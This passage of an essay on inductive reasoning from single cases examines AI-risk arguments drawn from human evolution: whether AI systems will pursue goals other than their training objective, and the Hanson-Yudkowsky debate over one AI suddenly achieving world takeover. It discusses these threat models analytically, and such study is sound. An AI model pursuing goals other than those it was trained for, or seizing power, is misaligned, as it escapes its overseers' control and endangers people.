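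A uniform prior depends on how one divides up the possibilities, so it is not a neutral choice. Zabell cites John Maynard Keynes, who asked whether people who know no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true. In 1924 the philosopher W. E. Johnson extended Laplace's rule to cases with $t$ possible outcomes, all equally probable at first. After one observation, the probability that the same outcome occurs next is $2/(1+t)$, which is 2/3 with two outcomes and 2/11 with ten. For AI goals, we could count two possibilities, "the training objective" and "something else", but "something else" covers many different goals. If we counted each separately, a mismatch would be nearly certain before we had looked at a single human.

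### When one case settles the matter

In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the physicist E. T. Jaynes describes a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar of an unknown compound. A small sample dissolves in water, and the chemist immediately infers that every sample would. Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve, and a negligible probability that all of them will, yet the chemist's inference seems quite right.

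Jaynes recommends a different prior for someone who doesn't know whether both outcomes are possible. It is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, which is concentrated near 0 and 1, so a single success makes it overwhelmingly likely that the rate is close to 1. On this account, Laplace's uniform prior suits someone who has already seen one success and one failure. After watching one sample dissolve and another fail to dissolve, the chemist can rule out both "it all dissolves" and "none of it dissolves", but needs more samples to estimate the rate.

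The chemist can be confident about the other grains because they are all the same compound. If the jar had held sweepings from the laboratory floor, the chemist would have learned little about the others from seeing one grain dissolve. Likewise, in the previous section's Golden Gate Bridge example, observing one car settled the question of the toll only for someone who knew that either all cars pay or none do. In the formula above, an all-or-nothing class has the largest possible variance, $\mu(1-\mu)$, and the probability after one success is exactly 1.

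One trial can also be nearly decisive when there are only two hypotheses and they predict very different things. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* gives the example of a market where every roulette wheel is either fair or a trick wheel that always stops at 10. A fair wheel has 37 numbers, so a 10 is 37 times as likely from a trick wheel. If the two kinds are equally common, a single 10 raises the probability of a trick wheel from 50% to 97%. If only one wheel in a thousand is a trick wheel, the same spin raises it from 0.1% to less than 4%.

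One result does less to distinguish between hypotheses when their predictions overlap more. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares several models of a die after a single roll that lands on six. The fair-die model is the most probable at 0.393, but a model that strongly favours low numbers still has a probability of 0.118.

What if a person gives some weight to "always" without assuming that the class is all-or-nothing? Bayes' theorem has a simple form for any hypothesis $H$ that implies the observation $E$:

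$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose a person assigns a 10% probability to the claim that every mind produced by selection or training strays from what the process rewards, and a 50% probability to finding that humans do. When they find it, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to 20%. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) discusses this kind of updating as the Bayesian answer to Hume's demand for an argument from experience to conclusions about the future.

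However, the hypothesis that humans stray and no other such mind does also implies the observation, so its probability doubles too. If the first hypothesis was five times as probable as this one before the observation, it is still five times as probable afterwards. Any reason to expect other minds to resemble humans in this respect must therefore come from somewhere other than the human case.

### The relevance weight

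All these calculations assume that the next trial comes from the same urn as the first, and people dispute whether that is true of humans and AI. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument from evolution in four steps before rejecting it. The third step includes the claim that developers make AI systems in a similar way to how evolution made humans.

Johnson and, later, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti replaced the picture of an urn with a precise condition. Trials are exchangeable for a person if reordering the outcomes doesn't change how probable the whole sequence seems to them. To treat humans and an advanced AI system as exchangeable, a person would have to find "humans stray, the AI system doesn't" exactly as probable as "the AI system strays, humans don't", which many people on both sides of the debate would refuse to do.

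A rough way to allow for this is to introduce a relevance weight $r$, the probability that source and target are governed by the same regularity. If they are, the person applies Laplace's rule and gets 2/3. If they aren't, the source case is irrelevant and the person keeps the prior of 1/2. The overall probability is

$$r \times \frac{2}{3} + (1-r) \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{6}.$$

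With $r = 0.1$ this is about 52%. Other priors give other results:

| Prior about the rate | Before | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 52% | 58% | 67% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| All-or-nothing, average 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| All-or-nothing, average 10% | 10% | 19% | 55% | 100% |

The bottom row shows that a precedent can matter even when its relevance weight is low. Someone who starts at 10%, and thinks that minds of this sort either all stray or all don't, should nearly double their estimate even if they see only a 10% chance that humans and AI share a regularity.

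If the relevance weight $r$ is zero, the observed case leaves a person's prior unchanged, and that prior may be high. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is therefore consistent in rejecting the argument while agreeing to some extent with its conclusion. The title of Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, taken literally, sets $r$ to zero for the claim about sudden gains in ability. Even if that is correct, it isn't a reason to think such gains are unlikely.

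One of the model's simplifying assumptions is that the source and the target have the same prior, which is why observing the source doesn't change $r$. Someone might instead think that animals are especially prone to mismatches. Say they start with $r = 0.5$ and expect a mismatch in humans with probability 0.5 if there is a shared regularity, but 0.9 if there isn't. They would then expect the mismatch from biology alone, and observing it should lower their $r$ to about 0.36.

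The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what happened in the source case. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* calls the usual premise about contraception misleading. It suggests that human evolution may be weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that AI systems will keep pursuing what developers trained them to pursue. Someone who accepts this should subtract $r/6$ instead of adding it, which gives about 48% when $r = 0.1$.

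A precedent can also make a repeat less likely, which the formula doesn't allow for. Engineers who have studied one bridge collapse are less likely to build another bridge with the same flaw. AI developers know about the contraception argument and can look for the problem it describes, which natural selection couldn't do. Zabell notes that the logician John Venn had raised cases where past successes make future ones less likely, and that de Finetti's more general rule allows for them.

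$r$ also treats relevance as complete or absent, although two processes may share one mechanism and differ in another. The formula ignores how someone chose this case over others. Nobody has measured $r$, so the 52% is no more reliable than the guess used for $r$. The calculation can still help identify what two people disagree about. If they agree on $r$ but differ by 40 percentage points on AI risk, further argument about evolution is unlikely to reduce that difference.

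### What philosophers say about single instances

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks a single careful experiment can be enough to generalise from if the experimenters have "sufficient control of the materials" and secure background knowledge. The examples are compounds with stable natures, much like the contents of Jaynes's jar. Cartwright's *Aristotelian natures and the modern experimental method* (2012) argues against the tradition, descending from Hume, that finds only regularities in nature. If things have natures, an experiment can reveal what a thing is disposed to do, but it is harder to see how one instance could reveal a regularity if regularities are all there is.

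W. V. Quine similarly held that an instance can confirm a generalisation when it belongs to a natural kind, a category that reflects real divisions in the world, such as a chemical element or perhaps a species. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that copper conducts. But a man in this room who is a third son does not support the claim that all men in this room are, since "men in this room" isn't a natural kind.

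Human evolution falls well short of Cartwright's standard. Nobody controlled it, and human brains, language, tools and social life changed together over a long period, so the outcome alone doesn't show which change produced it. By Quine's standard, the question is whether "minds produced by an optimisation process" is a natural kind. It may be, but applying one phrase to both organisms and neural networks isn't enough to make it one.

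Joseph Agassi pointed out a problem with relying on such conditions. People who argue by analogy usually don't know whether they are dealing with a natural kind, or which of its properties are essential. If every analogy has to be an induction from one instance, most analogies fail, and the likely result is scepticism about analogy in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that not all analogies should be forced into that form. But Yudkowsky's phrase "our one data point" presents the argument from human evolution as an induction from one instance.

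Hume's objection concerns the analogy's target, the universe. In the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes argues that the universe resembles a house and so had a designer. Philo, the sceptic, replies that the two are so unlike that the comparison supports at most "a guess, a conjecture, a presumption concerning a similar cause". His deeper objection is that we learn what causes what by seeing things of one kind regularly follow things of another. We have seen people build houses, but nobody has seen a universe begin, and there is only one.

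Cleanthes objects that the same complaint would count against Copernicus, since nobody had seen other earths move. Philo answers that we have seen other earths, because the Moon and the planets are bodies of the same sort and we can watch them turn. The answer is good, but it weakens his original complaint, because whether something is unique depends on how it is described. The Earth, for example, is unique as our home but not as a planet. Similarly, an AI system far more capable than any human would be the first of its kind under that description, but one of a great many under the description "trained neural network".

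### Strong conclusions from inside one case

Historians and political scientists often reach confident conclusions about a single event by testing many predictions about it, a method called process tracing. A causal account of one case implies what order things happened in, what the people involved knew, and what should be missing from the record.

During London's cholera outbreak of 1854, the physician John Snow suspected the water from a pump in Broad Street, while many of his contemporaries blamed bad air. If Snow was right, people who lived near the pump but drank something else should mostly have escaped, and the workers at a nearby brewery, who drank beer, did. A widow in Hampstead, miles away, breathed different air but had water from the pump delivered because she liked it. She died of cholera, and so did a niece who had drunk the water on a visit.

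Suppose that three such findings are each four times as likely if the account is true as if it is false. If they are independent, together they are $4^3 = 64$ times as likely. They would then raise the account's probability from 20% to about 94%, even though there has been only one outbreak. If two of the findings came from the same unreliable witness, they would count for less.

A hypothesis's predictions differ in how much they can support or weaken it. Whoever committed a murder in London must have been there, so an alibi clears a suspect, but being in London barely counts against one. Case-study researchers call this a hoop test, because the hypothesis has to jump through the hoop to survive. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis, but failing to find it barely weakens it.

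Researchers also look for crucial cases, where a theory faces unusually favourable or unfavourable conditions. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that every large organisation comes under the control of a small group, and studied socialist parties that were committed to democracy. If even they had fallen under such control, other organisations probably would too. Someone could call human evolution a crucial case because selection had an enormous amount of time to produce minds that want descendants and still failed. A critic could reply that failure was to be expected, because selection had no means of communicating with the animals it shaped. Calling a case crucial therefore requires a theory of what makes the outcome likely or unlikely, which a single case cannot supply.

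Process tracing establishes what caused the outcome in the source case. Applying the result elsewhere requires evidence that the same cause and the conditions it depends on are present there, and that nothing blocks it. Snow's findings were a good reason to worry about any well that sewage could reach, but they were not evidence about scurvy.

This limits how much research into human evolution can support an argument about AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some mechanism explains why humans don't pursue genetic fitness and, if it does, a 20% chance that it also operates in neural network training. If that is the only way for the two to share a regularity, $r$ is 0.12. Research on humans might raise the 60% to 95%, but $r$ would still be only 0.19. Raising it above 0.2 requires evidence about neural networks.

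### What counts as one case

Natural selection has produced only one species that builds a technological civilisation, but the number of cases depends on the question. If the question is whether natural selection produces eyes, there are many cases, because eyes evolved separately in many lineages. A broader reference class gives more cases, but they may be less relevant. For example, what beetles want is weak evidence about what an engineer wants.

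The number of cases also depends on which process someone takes as the source. If it is natural selection, all of humanity is one result. If it is learning within a lifetime, each person is a separate run, and there have been billions. These runs are not fully independent, because people inherit similar brains and grow up in societies that influence one another.

Many observations of one source pin down what happens in that source, and the relevance weight limits how much of this carries over to the target. Take the uniform prior and $r = 0.1$ again. One human who strays from genetic fitness gives 52% for the AI system. If every one of a billion humans strayed, the rate for humans would be practically 1, and the probability for the AI system would be

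$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

The other 999,999,999 people raise the probability that the AI system will stray by about three percentage points. Someone who treated them as a billion draws from an urn that also contained the AI system would be almost certain that it would stray. They would be wrongly assuming that observations which are independent of one another, given the facts about humans, are also independent evidence about things that aren't human. Zabell mentions a similar problem with ravens. People see only the ravens in their own neighbourhood, and seeing a thousand of those may teach them little about ravens on another continent.

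The extra cases are more useful because firms differ. A researcher can compare large firms with small ones, or firms under strict laws with firms under lax ones, and find out what makes a firm easier to control. If firms proved steadily harder to control as they became more capable, that pattern would strengthen the prior association between capability and loss of control, which a single firm could not do. The pattern would still have been observed only in organisations made of people.

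## How the choice of case biases the inference

The calculations so far have treated the source case as a random draw, but the precedents used in arguments about AI risk were not chosen at random. Some facts about human evolution had to be true for people to exist and observe them. Writers also usually know how a precedent turned out before they cite it.

### Evidence that observers could not have missed

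*The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) gives an example of how the way we find a case can make it worthless as evidence. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and the owner wants to know whether mice or rats are mostly to blame. The owner sets a trap that is too small for rats and catches a mouse. Unless mice are very rare, the first catch would have been a mouse on either theory, so it is not evidence against rats.

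Carter, a physicist, applies this to life on Earth. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that life is common on habitable planets, $R$ the hypothesis that it is rare, and $E$ the finding that life exists on the first habitable planet we examined, our own. A planet where life never arose has nobody to examine it, so $E$ was certain on either hypothesis. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Bayes' theorem then gives

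$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}.$$

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. Suppose life arises on half of all habitable planets if it is common and on one in a million if it is rare. Finding life on a second habitable planet, chosen at random, would then multiply the odds that life is common by 500,000.

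Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, adopt Daniel Whitmire's objection that Carter evaluates the probabilities at the wrong time. If a coin has landed heads $N$ times in a row, we should judge whether it is fair or two-headed by how probable that run was before the tosses, which is $(1/2)^N$ for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one, even though the run is now certain to have happened. Likewise, before life began, Earth was just another lifeless planet, and life was more likely to appear on it if life is common.

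The coin example leaves out the selection effect that Carter's argument relies on. Someone would have seen the coin even if it had landed tails, but if the Earth had stayed lifeless, nobody would have been here to record the failure. Anyone asking the question would have been asking about some other planet.

The dispute also matters less in practice than it might seem. If a theory predicts an average of $n$ communicating civilisations in the observable universe, the probability of at least one is $1 - e^{-n}$. Baak and Snoek reject theories that put this probability below 5%, which means $n$ below about 0.05. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, side with Carter, but they too find that our existence counts against theories on which observers would probably not arise anywhere. This constraint is weak, because with a million suitable planets and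 a one-in-a-million chance on each, at least one civilisation would arise 63% of the time. Our existence therefore favours a chance of one in two over one in a million by a factor of only 1.6.

### What the timing of events adds

Observers will always find that life arose on their planet, but the date could have varied. Carter noticed that evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation on Earth, and that the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years. The two processes are unrelated, so Carter thought it unlikely that evolution would typically need about as long as a star lasts. If it typically needed much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically needs much more, most planets never produce a civilisation, and the few that do have no particular reason to produce one very early. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably very rare.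 This conclusion depends heavily on his initial judgement that the two timescales are unlikely to be similar.

Others have drawn the more hopeful conclusion that life starts easily, because it appeared within several hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable. But Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, point out that if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve once life exists, a planet of the Earth's age has observers only if life started early there.

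In their model, life arises at a constant rate $\lambda$. Let $\Delta t_2$ be the period within which life had to start for observers to exist by now, and $\Delta t_1$ the shorter period within which it did start. Given that observers exist, the probability of such an early start is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta t_1}}{1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta t_2}}.$$

If $\lambda$ is very large, this probability is close to 1. If $\lambda$ is very small, it is close to $\Delta t_1/\Delta t_2$, because a single rare event is about equally likely to have happened at any point in the period. An early start therefore favours "life starts easily" over "life hardly ever starts" by a factor of about $\Delta t_2/\Delta t_1$. With $\Delta t_1 = 0.2$ and $\Delta t_2 = 3$ billion years, which Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, the factor is 15. With 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, it is only 1.1.

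Better dating of early life can raise the factor. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, gets odds of at least 3.8 to 1 for a rapid origin from fossils 3.7 billion years old. The odds rise to 13 to 1 if a recent estimate is correct that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. Brewer and colleagues maintain that the early start still does not rule out life being very rare. Both claims can be true, because a factor of 13 raises a starting probability of 0.1% only to 1.3%.

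### How hard it was to evolve intelligence

The same selection effect could undermine the argument that, because blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask whether our existence shows that intelligence was easy to evolve. They compare "Non-hard Intelligence", under which most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence, with "Hard Intelligence", under which only one in $10^{1000}$ does. In both cases, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

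Whether this makes the likelihood ratio 1 depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. If you are one of these people, how likely is it that the coin landed tails?

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 50% likely, because you would exist either way. If you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because only 1% of the people would be in those rooms if the coin landed tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. You should therefore start out thinking tails is 100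 times as likely as heads, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the two equally likely.

If Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence seemed equally likely beforehand, the Self-Indication Assumption makes Non-hard Intelligence about $10^{1000}$ times as likely. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in the assumption should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Many people find it absurd to be this certain on the basis of little more than their own existence, and Brewer and colleagues reject a related theory for this reason.

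The Self-Sampling Assumption makes the answer depend much more on biology. Observers had to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not anywhere else. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants, whose lineages separated from ours later, are also very intelligent. These cases count against the idea that going from a simple nervous system to a crow's or an octopus's brain takes extraordinary luck.

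Animals that evolved intelligence separately, such as octopuses, leave plenty of room for luck elsewhere. Nervous systems evolved only once, so the common ancestor may already have had something rare that made intelligence possible later. Similarly, all the separately evolved kinds of eyes rely on proteins that the common ancestor had. An octopus's brain may also be a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, as a chess program is on the way to general intelligence. Shulman's slides on the same subject list three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step from animals like crows is hard, or the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't show which is true, because the first one to appear may prevent others from evolving.

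The timing of the steps in a successful case helps show which of them depended on luck. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would take 1, 10 or 100 hours on average, but in the successful attempts each of these takes about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. A lock that took a million years on average would also take about that long in the successful attempts.

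Evolution's improbable steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the history of any planet that has observers. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) shows that if $n$ such steps must happen in order within a habitable period $T$, the average gap between them and the average time left after the last one are both $T/(n+1)$. If the Earth is habitable for 6 billion years and has about 1 billion left, that suggests roughly five hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them occurred in the 6 million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees', which is about a thousandth of the whole period. They conclude that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

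### Which precedents the selection effect weakens

The chimpanzee precedent is partly exposed to this bias. Every civilisation comes from a lineage that went from something like an ape's abilities to building telescopes, so the fact that ours did is weak evidence of how often lineages do so. A wide gap between a civilisation and its nearest living relatives may also be normal, for example if the first species to develop a civilisation usually outlives its closest rivals, as humans did. But the speed of the change and the small increase in brain size it needed can still be evidence, because observers could have found otherwise.

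The contraception precedent seems to avoid this bias, because an observer need not be indifferent to genetic fitness. A species whose members wanted as many descendants as possible could still study its own evolution, and it would find that selection had produced the goal it favoured. Humans could have found the same about themselves but didn't. Anyone debating AI does have to live in a technological society, far from the conditions in which their drives evolved, so they were bound to find a distribution shift. But that didn't guarantee they would find their drives working poorly under it.

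There may even be a small bias in the other direction. Brewer and colleagues argue that we should count individual observers rather than civilisations. A species determined to have descendants would presumably be very numerous, so if such species were common, a randomly chosen observer would probably belong to one. That we don't is then slightly stronger evidence that such species are rare.

Citing corporations as a reassuring analogy has a more obvious weakness. If corporations had wiped out humanity, nobody would be around to cite them, so our survival alone is weak evidence of how likely they were to do it. Lesser disasters would have left witnesses, so it is better evidence that companies have rarely seized permanent control of a large country, for example.

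### Precedents that advocates picked

Advocates can create a similar bias by searching for a case that suits them. Suppose AI has five equally relevant precedents, each of which independently supports pessimism with probability 0.7 if pessimism is correct and 0.3 if it isn't. If someone picks one at random and it supports pessimism, the odds in favour of pessimism rise by a factor of $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3.

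A determined pessimist will look through all five cases and mention one that fits. The chance of finding at least one is $1 - 0.3^5$, or 99.8%, if pessimism is correct, and $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, if it isn't. Hearing about the case therefore multiplies the odds that pessimism is correct by only 1.2, because the search was likely to find a pessimistic precedent either way. An optimist who searches the same five cases will probably find a reassuring one.

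People in a dispute can do this in good faith because of the reference class problem. A reference class is a group of cases used to predict a new case that belongs to it, and every new case belongs to many such groups. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs with smokers, who die earlier than average, and with runners, who live longer. The class of 60-year-old smokers who run marathons fits better but has few members to learn from. An advanced AI system belongs with computer programs, new technologies, products of an optimisation process and powerful agents. We can't work out which class to use from the frequencies within each one.

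The Self-Sampling Assumption also requires a reference class, the set of observers among whom one counts oneself. Brewer and colleagues argue that this choice is mostly harmless. A woman from Wales who wants to estimate the Welsh share of the British population will reach the same conclusion whether she treats herself as a random Briton or a random human, provided the class is at least as large as the one she is asking about. Their solution works when one class contains the other, so it doesn't help someone who must choose between computer programs and powerful agents, since neither class contains the other.

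### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where abstractions come from

Hanson and Yudkowsky ran into this problem in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI system could suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

Hanson's precedent was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who planned in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and the team dispersed without achieving a takeover. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". His own precedent was the first molecule that copied itself, from which all life on Earth descends. He asked Hanson what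 distinguished Engelbart from the two occasions when a "world takeover" had succeeded.

The rate of world takeovers is roughly zero among teams that improve their own tools, such as Engelbart's. A class made up of world takeovers, such as the origin of life, has a rate of 100% only because it leaves out every failure. A fair comparison would include self-copying molecules that died out, but those left no trace. Any observer was also bound to find the origin of life in their past, which isn't true of Engelbart's project.

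Hanson also used a broader class of cases, made up of the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth sped up sharply each time, and Hanson extrapolated to a future transition after which the economy would double in a week to a month. Yudkowsky objected to projecting a trend past a change in its cause. For example, computer chips got faster at a steady rate for decades while human engineers designed them, but that record is weak evidence of how fast chips would improve if the designers thought a million times faster.

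Yudkowsky called such comparisons superficial, but Hanson replied that no feature is superficial for every purpose. A hammer's colour doesn't affect how hard it is to carry, but it matters if you want to hang the hammer on a wall. An abstraction, a description that keeps some features and ignores others, should suit the question. Hanson took his abstractions from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had mostly worked out his own, and few other people had used them.

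Yudkowsky replied by asking where the abstractions came from. Using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". In his example, we could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either by classing him with humans, who have died when they drank it, or by working out what the poison does to his nerves and muscles. Even Hanson's hammer example showed the need for causal reasoning. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but imagining how to pack a ten-foot pin shows that shape matters too.

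Hanson is right that similarity depends on the question, which is also why Bartha asks for a connection to the particular feature being inferred. But economists tested their abstractions on economies in which people did the inventing, and self-improving AI would change that. Their long record therefore supports a forecast about AI less than it would support one about another human industry. Yudkowsky's alternative also has a serious weakness and needs tests of its own, since a person can pick a convenient causal story as easily as a convenient precedent.

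Both men also had trouble describing the target. Hanson wrote that they agreed on two feasible routes to machine intelligence, writing it by hand and copying human brains in software. Developers instead built today's leading systems by training neural networks.

### Listing rival cases first

One remedy is to list the candidate precedents before drawing a conclusion from any of them. Suppose someone reports all five cases in the example, and four support pessimism. The odds then rise by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or about 13, because the one contrary case cancels one of the four. If three support it, the factor is 2.3. Either report is more informative than a single case that an advocate picked.

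A list of cases helps only if the rule for including them doesn't depend on how they turned out. "Projects that used their own products to improve themselves" is a usable rule, but "world takeovers" is not, because it selects cases by their outcome. Someone who asks whether optimisation produces minds that pursue what they were optimised for should list selective breeding, a precedent critics often prefer, alongside human evolution. Letting an opponent add cases would also help, since people remember the ones that suit their argument.

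Listing the cases is only a partial remedy, because it leaves open what counts as one case, whether the cases are independent and how relevant each one is. Hanson allowed for some of this by giving a probability between a quarter and a half that the series of growth transitions would not continue roughly as before.

A list can still show two people what they disagree about. Engelbart's tools made his engineers more productive, but the engineers still had to think of the next improvement. Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff requires an AI system that thinks of the next improvement itself. Both sides could have accepted that difference without agreeing on a reference class, and then asked how much of the work of improving AI a given system could do.

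## Do humans fail to pursue genetic fitness?

A precedent can support very little if the facts about it are wrong. The contraception precedent depends on three claims about humans: that natural selection optimised them for inclusive genetic fitness, that they do not value it, and that the mismatch is large. Critics dispute all three.

### Was fitness what selection optimised?

Kaj Sotala denies that humans fail to pursue genetic fitness in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), a post also titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits in particular environments. Fitness is a number biologists calculate to measure how strongly selection favours those traits.

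Sotala illustrates this with a moth breeder. Suppose a gene for wing colour has a light variant and a dark variant, and every moth carries two copies of the gene. The breeder has 36 moths with two light copies, 48 with one of each, and 16 with two dark copies. The breeder judges all 36 light moths, 36 mixed ones and 8 dark ones pale enough to breed. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The original moths carried 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the fitness of the light variant is 5,400/120 = 45, and that of the dark variant is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

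The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two numbers measure how much that helped the light variant. It would be odd to say the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness, since whatever trait a breeder selects will have the highest fitness by definition. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. Selection favoured dark moths when soot blackened England's industrial cities, and they became common there. When the pollution cleared, it favoured light moths, which took over again.

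Selection can even reduce a population's average fitness. In one of Sotala's textbook examples, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The trees spread until they have replaced all the bushes. They then shade one another and spend energy on wood that could have gone into fruit, so they leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

Commenters on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* reply that a shifting target doesn't distinguish evolution from AI training. In reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results, the behaviour that earns the reward often changes during training. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may win with a crude tactic until the copies learn to block it, but it is rewarded for winning throughout. We can likewise describe selection for long fur in a cold period and short fur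 in a warm one as constant selection for a single strategy, "long fur if it's cold, otherwise short".

Sotala answers that a winning position in Go always looks much the same, whereas selection can reverse completely. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their rivals and an antidote that protects themselves. Once the rivals are dead, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes the toxin and later the antidote. The toxin then becomes useful again, and the cycle restarts.

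Both descriptions fit the same history, and the moth breeder analogy doesn't help us choose between them. A breeder prefers light wings regardless of how many offspring any moth leaves, but nature has no such preference. As the soot came and went, the only constant was that variants leaving more copies became more common. Sotala is right that this is close to a tautology, but someone could still want as many descendants as possible in any climate, and would then be pursuing what all the favoured traits had in common. So the premise holds if it means only that selection kept promoting whatever left more copies, but not if it means that evolution had a goal. Soares agrees that evolution isn't the kind of thing that can want anything.

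### Molecules or traits

People also disagree about which sense of "gene" is relevant. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people care about their children and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but ask, "But genes, specifically?" *The Evolution Argument Sucks* quotes this passage and objects that it uses the wrong sense of the word. Biologists use "gene" to mean a stretch of DNA, but also to mean a unit of heredity, regardless of what it is made of.

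If selection favoured copies of the DNA molecule itself, we would expect animals to fill their cells with spare copies of their genome, since DNA takes very few resources to make. They don't, and human red blood cells even eject the nucleus, which holds their DNA. A spare copy inside a cell doesn't produce another animal with the same traits, so it doesn't increase fitness. On this view, passing on your traits is the same as spreading your genes, and many people want to pass on their traits.

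This is right about the biology, apart from some oddities such as stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. It also weakens one of Soares's (2022) arguments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Soares asks whether parents care that their children have genomes, and whether they would feel that almost everything of value was lost if the children moved onto silicon. The commenter TurnTrout replies that our evolutionary history fits "spread your genome" and "spread the pattern of information that makes you up" equally well, because until now DNA has always carried the pattern. The maze with red doors has the same ambiguity. Parents who don't care about DNA therefore haven't clearly departed from what evolution selected for.

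Even with the correction, humans are not fitness maximisers, because most people could pass on their traits to many more children than they try to have.

### What people want

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes hypothetical creatures that care only about inclusive genetic fitness. They have sex only to reproduce and never use birth control. They eat because they have worked out that reproduction requires food, and they give up sweets as soon as sweets become harmful. Women past menopause look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves when they become too ill to be worth feeding.

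Humans are obviously not pure fitness maximisers, and Soares hopes this is uncontroversial. To illustrate, he imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that serves your fitness better. If you worry that potential partners would find you less attractive, the offer includes an adjustment to compensate. A more extreme offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Soares expects readers to be appalled, though a pure fitness maximiser would be delighted.

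Their reaction shows that they don't value fitness above everything else, but they may still give it some weight. A mother might refuse to die and be replaced by a slightly better parent even though she loves her children. Soares says he would eagerly accept a similar offer from something that would pursue his own deepest values. But he adds that he would expect it to bring him back before long, so he would be giving up much less.

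Rob Bensinger suggests a better test in the comments on Soares's post. Richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, so parents might get more descendants by raising many poor children with few options than by raising a few prosperous ones. This may not work, but parents who cared about fitness for its own sake would be seriously tempted to try it. Most parents would presumably find the idea repellent, because they want their children to be happy. Unlike the offer to kill and replace you, this test separates caring about children from caring about fitness.

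People do have strong desires that track fitness. They try to stay alive and help their relatives, and they usually want children. Shoshannah Tekofsky, another commenter, knows people who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. She calls humans "mediocre IGF maximizers" (IGF is inclusive genetic fitness) in an environment that is changing unusually fast.

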